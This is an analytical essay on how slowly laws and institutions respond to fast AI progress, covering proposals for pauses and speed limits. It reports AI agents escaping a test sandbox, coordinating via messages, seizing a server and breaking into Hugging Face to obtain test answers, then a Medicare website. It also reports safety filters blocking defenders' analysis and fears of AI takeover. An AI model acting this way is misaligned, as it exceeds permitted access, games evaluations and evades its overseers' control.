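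Law and regulation tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern, which writers on technology policy now usually call the pacing problem. In the 1980s, the British scholar David Collingridge described a related difficulty. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, it is too embedded to change easily. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. Major legislation takes years, and the evidence that should inform it also arrives slowly. That evidence may be getting harder to collect because AI models have become better at distinguishing safety tests from real use.

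Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked European specialists in AI policy whether AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. Of the 22 who answered in 2024, ten thought this likely and eight very likely (reported as 81% combined), while four were neutral. The researchers had invited 203 people, and only two of the 22 worked in industry, so the survey mainly shows what academics, think tanks and officials close to EU policy expected.

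One respondent called the pacing problem an old argument that is not universally true. European data protection law and the AI Act set out values that new products have to meet, and mostly avoid naming particular technologies. A law against discrimination in hiring applies to new hiring software from its first day, however it works. In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT four months after its release, using a law that was already years old. OpenAI made changes and restored the service within a month.

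Old laws only help if somebody enforces them, though. When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the AI Act from going out of date, 84% of the panel said money and staff for enforcement were important, while 61% said the same of a definition of AI that isn't tied to specific technologies.

### Five response times

How long an institution takes to respond depends on which events we count as the start and end of the response. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* proposes counting a response only when it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or delivers actual help, which excludes announcements and early consultations. The table roughly follows that rule.

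| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test, July 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, March 1970 | 24.6 years |
| Scientists warn that CFC gases could destroy ozone, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol in force, January 1989 | 14.5 years |
| Commission proposes the EU AI Act, April 2021 | First high-risk duties apply, December 2027 | 6.6 years |
| Scientists publish the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence, January 2020 | First vaccination outside a trial, December 2020 | 11 months |
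| Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | US Congress approves a $700 billion rescue, 3 October 2008 | 18 days |

These are famous cases, not a representative sample, and other starting points would give different figures. The 2008 crisis had been building for more than a year before Lehman, a large investment bank, failed. The ozone treaty looks much faster if measured from May 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, because governments signed the Montreal Protocol only 28 months later.

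The AI Act became law in August 2024, a little over three years after it was proposed, and its bans on a few practices applied from February 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as machinery. The second date is more than seven years after the Act was proposed.

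AI changed a great deal while legislators were working on the Act. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the length of the tasks that AI systems could complete doubled about every seven months before 2024. At that rate, it grew nearly 50-fold between the proposal and the Act becoming law. One European respondent recalled that the original scheme, which sorted AI by the risk of each use, could not handle general-purpose models well, so legislators added separate provisions for them. Another said that the Act had taken years to draft and that many people still thought it was rushed.

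Slow institutions sometimes succeed because the danger is slow too. Only five countries had tested nuclear weapons by 1970, largely because making the material for a bomb takes big, expensive plants. An arms treaty could therefore take 25 years to come into force while most countries still had no bomb. CFCs also did their damage over decades. In the earlier lag model, these institutions had long response times, but the quantities they were following grew slowly enough for them to succeed anyway.

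### Why the bank rescue and the vaccines were quick

On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman failed, the US Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. It could do this without a new law because Congress had given it emergency lending powers in the 1930s. The larger rescue of the banks required legislation, but Treasury officials had sketched an emergency plan in April. The Dow Jones share index fell 7% on 29 September, when the House of Representatives rejected the first bill. The House passed an amended version four days later.

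Legislators thus had a plan to work from and could see the harm from delay within hours. They needed nobody else's agreement, and the help was money, which can be delivered quickly. Fixing the rules that had allowed the crisis took longer. Congress passed its main financial reform, the Dodd–Frank Act, 22 months after Lehman's failure, and regulators spent years more writing the detailed rules.

The vaccines were quick for partly similar reasons. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Research on related viruses had already shown which protein to target. The remaining eleven months went mostly on testing and manufacturing, which governments shortened by paying companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators examined results as they came in, and could authorise emergency use under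 existing laws. Widespread infection also sped up the trials, because a trial has to wait until enough volunteers catch the disease.

The COVID-19 vaccines were the first to go from the start of development to approval in less than about four years. But delivery was slow, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

Neither success would be easy to repeat with AI. Officials in 2008 and 2020 could see the emergency in share prices and hospital wards. If AI research accelerated, it would do so inside a few companies, and the public might see no comparable signs. Eleven months was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, but a capability that doubles every four months would grow nearly sevenfold in that time.

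### Two break-ins in 2026

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long it can take just to find out what an AI system has done. In both, OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computers without permission. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running programs or visiting websites.

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got out, worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the test answers, and broke in between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face was the first victim to learn of the incident.

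According to OpenAI's August technical report, there had been signs for weeks. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a second alarm, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They shut it down the same day and restarted the tests on 7 July with new protections, but agents were on the internet again by 8 July.

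OpenAI reacted quickly on 5 July, and its agents took about a day after the restart to find another way out. Understanding what was happening took longest, because the managers responsible for security incidents didn't know that the agents had a message board, or why it mattered. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Hugging Face had less information but acted sooner. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face wanted to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the AI companies' safety filters,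 meant to prevent hacking, blocked the work. This slowed Hugging Face down, and it turned to an open model that it could run on its own computers.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and worked out its own role a day later. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity before the two companies were in contact. Fuller accounts took another five weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 37-page analysis and a 91-page one by METR and Redwood Research both appeared on 26 August. OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

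The second victim was the Australian government. An agent researching medical spending got past the blocks on a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, and reached non-public files. The government says the agent saw no personal records. OpenAI found out only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review earlier incidents.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
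|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Did the victim notice by itself? | Yes, within days | No |
| OpenAI finds out | 19–20 July | August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |
| From break-in to the victim being told | 9 days | 12 weeks |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives the June, August and September dates. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) puts the break-in on 18 July, but other reports put it in June, which fits the prime minister's complaint that OpenAI took three months to tell him.

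In the Australian case, OpenAI took more than six weeks to discover the break-in, then waited at least ten days, and possibly more than a month, before emailing a general public address. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* says that the agency that runs the site then took five days to inform the government's cyber security centre, and that the prime minister's office heard only on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. According to KBIA, officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September.

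Twelve days passed between a stray email and a technical briefing, which is quick compared with legislation. Most of the delay came before the government knew it had anything to respond to, and its own security agencies had not noticed. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learnt to inform people even when its information was incomplete.

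Governments mostly learn about AI much less directly than this. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI becomes able to transform society in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will come too late to guide decisions.

### The case that institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known argument against a sudden transformation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not unimportant. They distinguish between new AI methods, products based on them, people's adoption of those products, and diffusion, in which whole industries change how they work. Methods may improve within months, but AI affects the economy and society in the later stages, which are limited by how fast people, organisations and laws can change. They expect these effects to take decades.

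One of their examples explains why the gains from electricity came so late. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit until owners rearranged the factory around the new power source and retrained the workers.

They also distinguish between having used AI and depending on it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people now use leading AI systems every week, and that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. But asking a chatbot one question a week changes much less than redesigning a hospital around AI would. In much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI.

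The essay argues that slow adoption can hold back AI itself, because developers can't learn everything in a laboratory. A self-driving car has to drive in real traffic before its makers know where it fails, and because its mistakes can kill, they have to expand its use gradually. Each stage of use provides the experience needed for the next. If most valuable abilities are like driving, slow institutions slow the growth of those abilities as well as their use.

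If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the delay also protects people, because courts and regulators can learn from the early uses of a system before many people rely on it. The argument is strong for work where errors are dangerous and somebody has to accept responsibility, but much weaker for work that companies can check automatically and use themselves, such as most of the AI research described in the previous section.

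### A century of change in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect advanced AI to bring about a century of technological development in less than ten years. They start from the growth of research effort, which is about 4% a year for humans worldwide. By their estimate, the amount of research-relevant thinking that AI can do grows about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given quality gets ten times cheaper each year and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. At 4% a year, human effort would take 82 years to grow 25-fold. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort should therefore grow far faster than before.

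One thought experiment compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. The first Moon landing comes in 1929. The project to build an atomic bomb begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

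MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI will speed up technological change much more than human thinking and institutions. If everything sped up equally, only the dates of events would change. But people can't think, talk or learn ten times faster, and elections and parliaments keep to their calendars. They compare this to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think AI advisers might help a great deal, but decisions would still be limited by how fast people think and by institutional schedules.

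Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the growth in research effort and still reject the conclusion, because much of the change between 1925 and 2025 was not research. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but doctors had enough to treat large numbers of patients only in the mid-1940s, after chemists had learnt to purify it and companies had built plants to make it. Even if AI had made the discovery in an afternoon, companies would still have had to build the plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for some of this, as they expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics.

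Both sides therefore expect human decisions and institutions to remain slow. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will mainly slow AI down, while MacAskill and Moorhouse think it will mainly make it harder for people to deal with AI. Which effect is larger depends on whether a particular use of AI has to go through an institution first.

### Viruses spread by themselves, vaccines don't

A harmful use of AI may be able to skip steps that a protective use can't. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a released virus spreads from person to person on its own, while every dose of a vaccine has to go through a factory, a distribution system and a clinic.

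Designing a vaccine faster would have done little to speed up the response to Covid-19. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, less than 1% of the time between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first vaccination outside a trial, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only those two days. Infections can also grow faster than the supply of vaccines. If infections double every week, a two-week delay at the start of an outbreak means four times as many infected people, while two extra weeks of production add only two weeks' worth of doses.

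The order in which abilities arrive can make this worse. AI that helps people design dangerous viruses might appear before companies have good safeguards against requests for such help, or before governments have built up stocks of medicines and protective equipment.

The comparison doesn't hold for every kind of threat. In cyber security, attack and defence are both largely digital, so Chan and colleagues think both could move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. They add in a note that human organisations may still slow the defenders down. A software company can write a fix in an hour, but a hospital may test it for weeks for fear that it will shut down something a patient needs, a worry that doesn't slow attackers.

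AI can help defenders keep up, but only if they have it and are allowed to use it quickly. The break-ins of 2026 fit this. Hugging Face, a company full of AI specialists, detected and contained an attack by some of the most capable AI systems in the world in a few days. The Australian government did not notice a much simpler intrusion.

### Where AI has to wait

New medicines have to wait for institutions more than almost anything else does. A company must test a drug on volunteers and a regulator must examine the results, and much of the time is spent seeing whether patients recover. Software can enter a hospital more easily. One program, from the American company Epic, was supposed to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it before independent researchers published a test in 2021, in which it missed two-thirds of the cases and produced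 many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to show that good results in a developer's own tests may not hold up in practice.

Courts are similar. An AI can draft a legal argument in a minute, but the other side is entitled to time to reply and only a judge can decide the case. Lawyers need no permission to use a chatbot, however. In March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, lawyers in New York filed a document citing court decisions that the program had invented. The judge fined them $5,000 that June under ordinary rules about honest filings. The court handled this case easily, but thousands at once would be harder, because AI speeds up filing cases much more than judging them.

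Factories adopt robots slowly for physical as well as legal reasons. American car plants began using industrial robots in 1961. In 2024, according to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, manufacturers worldwide had 177 robots for every 10,000 employees. A firm has to buy the machine, have its safety certified, fit it into the building and reorganise the work around it. But the paper warns that once robots running on general AI models are installed, their makers could improve them all with a software update. Factories would still have to wait for the initial installation, but later improvements might arrive with almost no delay.

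### Where it doesn't

Most software doesn't need a licence, a building or a change in the law, so a company can release a new model to millions of customers on the day it is ready. Customers may take years to reorganise their work around it, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but they have to change less to use a program that does a task well by itself than factory owners did to use electric motors.

AI companies have even less to wait for when they use their own systems in research. They don't have to find customers or persuade a regulator that the system is safe for the public, and they know the work well enough to check the results. The EU's AI Act exempts research and development done before a product reaches the market. Chan and colleagues write that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside seeing it. Existing reporting rules either don't properly cover this use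 or don't specify what companies have to report.

The Hugging Face attack also showed that a system can affect the outside world before anyone releases it. The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to sell. It had gone through none of the stages of adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, yet it ran its own commands on another company's servers. The damage was limited, and one incident can't show how often this will happen. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's effects come through adoption doesn't cover such cases.

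Some institutions slow AI laboratories indirectly. Data centres need building permits and grid connections, so planning offices and power companies add to the construction delays that limit computing power over several years, though not over a few months.

Suppose an AI system for hospitals takes two years to get approved, and a laboratory produces a new generation of models every three months. Patients get a system eight generations behind the laboratory's latest. If the laboratory speeds up to one generation a month, they get one that is 24 generations behind. In both cases, the regulator delays the benefit to patients by two years and doesn't delay the laboratory.

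Slow institutions could still hold back AI research by limiting the money available for it. AI companies buy computers with their revenue and with investment based on expected revenue, and customers who are waiting for approval to use AI don't pay for it. So far this has not been much of a constraint, since the leading companies' revenue has been growing several-fold a year and programming, one of the main uses of their systems, rarely has to wait for approval. That could change if the next rounds of investment depend on income from hospitals, courts and factories.

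## Can institutions be made faster, or AI development slower?

AI laboratories rarely have to wait for regulators, so the gap between AI and institutions will shrink only if institutions respond faster or laboratories deliberately slow down. In the earlier lag model, the share of current capability that an institution's rules fit depends on the growth rate multiplied by the response time, so halving either has the same effect. If capability doubles every four months and the response time is three years, either change raises the share from 14% to 24%.

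Other results differ.

| | Share of capability the rules fit | How old the rules are | Growth in capability over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14% | 11 months | 64-fold |
| Development at half the speed | 24% | 16 months | 8-fold |
| Institution twice as fast | 24% | 8 months | 64-fold |

Slower AI development gives every institution and safety researchers more time, while a faster regulator helps only in its own field. But slowing development also delays the benefits of AI, while speeding up a regulator does not and may bring good products to market sooner.

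Response times also have a lower limit, because people have to read, argue and vote. If development became ten times faster, an institution would have to cut its response time from three years to under four months just to keep its 14% fit. Laboratories can slow down as much as they like, but most of them profit from going fast.

### The case for pacing

An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable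 swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he would also use the time to monitor and isolate models better, improve tests, and research what happens inside models.

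He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states, especially China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its trial-and-error training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation that week to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, though the AI companies had no formal agreement.

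In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). By late November, it had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (thezvi, *AI #196*). We can't tell from these releases when the pause ended, because OpenAI may have trained both models before it began.

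On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training its next model, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller experiments continued, which makes up for some of the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January.

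Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The post accepts that the company probably did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, so the delay did not interrupt its sales. Evaluators inside the company could confirm the dates, if Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

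The lag model suggests that a six-week pause by every developer would do little for institutions. The institution with a three-year response time would go from fitting 14% of current capability to fitting 17%, and half of that gain would disappear within three and a half months of the restart. A full year's pause would raise the fit to 38%, but the gain would fade just as quickly. Every later model would still arrive six weeks or a year later than it otherwise would have, which would give some extra time to anyone working towards a fixed goal, such as a reliable way to detect deception.

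### Speed limits

A limit that stays in force would avoid this fading. Ord's suggestions include monthly caps on capability gains, enforced pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement. He worries that if each release brings a much larger jump, society will lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a speed limit in federal law, with a waiting period that would initially last 60 to 90 days, along with risk assessments, outside audits, embedded evaluators and rules on the pace of development. According to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, he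 compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

Suppose a model takes three months to train and then immediately starts work on its successor. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 15%, and a 90-day wait doubles it. If AI cut the rest of the cycle to a week, a 14-day wait would make it three times as long and a 90-day wait 14 times as long. The rule would therefore slow development only a little now, but a great deal during an intelligence explosion. It also sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's proof rules out a mathematical singularity.

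But the wait doesn't limit how much each cycle achieves, and the previous model can continue the research in the meantime. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic currently decides what counts as safety work.

A cap on capability would limit the gain directly. A limit of 19% a month, for example, would let capability double only every four months. But capability is hard to measure. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Companies could pass each level only after showing that they had safeguards for the next, UA.News reports. OpenAI wants to track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is on average as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among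 eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity would also miss much of what models gain from later training and better tools.

### Noticing sooner

An institution has to notice a change, decide what to do and then do it. If these steps take 12, 18 and 6 months, an institution that decided instantly would still need a year and a half to respond.

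Reporting rules shorten the time it takes institutions to notice that AI development is speeding up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* recommends that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their methods are improving, how they divide spending between people and computing power, and whether AI helps make high-stakes research decisions. The best evidence that such information matters is a forecaster's response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected AI able to do all of AI research in about 2030. According to thezvi, he now expects it in 2027, and METR's report was the biggest single reason. No government has yet shown that it would react to such information as quickly.

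Reports also have to cover the changes that matter. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while workers keep picking and packing them. Employment statistics stay the same because everyone still has a job, even though the work in each job has changed.

Evaluators inside companies can notice things that companies do not report. Under Amodei's plan, they would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions. Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators. The idea comes partly from banking, where government supervisors work alongside employees. American supervisors were already inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it, so access does not guarantee that anyone will recognise a danger or act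 on it.

The amount of material is another problem. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Reviewing 30,000 incidents at ten minutes each would take a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, about two and a half people, a year. Evaluators will need AI to help them, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

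### Deciding in advance

Agreeing on rules in advance removes most of the time spent deciding. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare measures now and activate them as evidence appears, because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Amodei proposes a checkpoint at which a model that reached a certain capability could go no further until its developer had shown that it had specific safety properties.

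This has worked outside AI, as when the Federal Reserve rescued AIG under emergency powers it already had. But officials still had to choose to use those powers, and even an automatic rule needs a measurement that everyone accepts. METR, for example, has already disagreed with Anthropic about one of the company's early warning thresholds. An outside body has to decide whether a threshold has been crossed, because the company bound by it has an incentive to find that it hasn't.

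Some preparation would also shorten the last step, which is putting a decision into effect. Chan and colleagues suggest working out with data centre operators, before an emergency, how to pause particular AI research jobs. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* proposes funds that pay out automatically to workers who lose income to robots. Neither proposal comes with evidence from a trial.

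Governments could also use AI to speed up their own work. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. AI could help with reading and drafting, but much of the delay comes from other steps. Suppose a new rule takes 24 months, with ten spent on analysis and drafting and 14 on consultation, negotiation and votes. If AI makes the analysis and drafting ten times faster, the rule still takes 15 months. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments use AI in this way, but offer no evidence on how much time it would save. They also want safeguards to make sure that government AI obeys the law.

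### Would anyone else slow down?

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals won't slow down too. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and halves its pace while its nearest rival keeps going at full speed. The rival catches up after a year and takes the lead. The slowdown has delayed the most advanced AI by six months, the length of the company's original lead, and slowing down even more wouldn't have delayed it any longer.

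Competition has already weakened Anthropic's promise to pause. In February 2026, the company removed its unconditional commitment to do so if its safeguards were inadequate, and it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead. Its delay in November is consistent with this, since it was one of the leaders by then. Amodei said in October that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably erased much of Anthropic's lead of several months. Companies may therefore slow down voluntarily when their competitive position allows it, which is a weak basis for a policy.

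Companies could agree to slow down together, but competition law may treat that as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei therefore wants a law that covers every company near the frontier, and says federal rules should be a minimum that individual states can exceed. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

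Competition with China leads Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, to the opposite conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably necessary. He favors pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would want research to resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing to China. Paul Christiano, who in 2018 expected a gradual takeoff, now also calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better, and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

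An American pause looks unlikely soon. President Trump has been sceptical of calls to slow down, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei and Altman that the industry needs to. Huang has an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if companies trained fewer models. The companies calling for limits have interests too, and critics accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, and that business loses influence when the public is paying attention. Chan and colleagues point to a different abuse, in which a government uses badly written limits to slow down every company except one it favours.

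Trump opposes slowing down, but he doesn't oppose everything that would help institutions respond faster. In August, the White House planned to vet the most advanced models before their general release. Amodei says that its voluntary accord with AI companies recommends steps like his embedded evaluators, and the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

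### What waiting costs

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI leads to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year would result in 100,000 more deaths.

The harm from a slowdown could be much smaller. If doctors can run trials on only 100 new drugs a year, patients gain nothing when AI designs 1,000 instead of 500. Hospitals could also keep using existing models under a limit on frontier research. Faster trials and approvals would save lives whether or not anyone slowed AI development. But if progress in medicine does depend on more capable models, a slowdown would harm patients, and its supporters have to show that it reduces the risk of catastrophe enough to justify that harm.

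### Is the intelligence explosion the right thing to argue about?

On his blog, Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that slowing AI development would achieve much. He argues that if AI can reach a threshold that sets off an intelligence explosion, it will. Halving the pace would only move the date from 2028 to 2030, say, or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing the explosion would require stopping AI progress completely, which he thinks is impossible. Once it began, he argues, alignment research would immediately fall behind, and the superintelligent AI would decide its own alignment.

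Two to five years is longer than Congress took to pass its main reform after the 2008 financial crisis, though the time could be wasted. Amodei is much more hopeful than Lifland or Smith that researchers could solve alignment in that time. Smith also assumes that pacing would only postpone the explosion, but a mandatory wait between generations or a monthly cap on capability gains would also slow it once it began, if somebody could enforce the limit on every developer.

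Smith also points out that ordinary AI progress is already extremely fast. In three years, AI went from adding numbers unreliably to solving problems that had defeated mathematicians, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to be better than people in most fields within a few years even if progress stays steady. If so, arguing over whether an explosion will happen distracts from preparing for a change nearly as large.

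He is right that institutions need to speed up in either case, but the two cases call for different measures. If capability keeps doubling every four months, a regulator that cuts its response time from three years to six months will have rules that fit about half of current capability. If progress becomes ten times as fast, its rules will fit only about 9%. They would then be of little use, and governments would have to rely mostly on limits already in force inside the laboratories.
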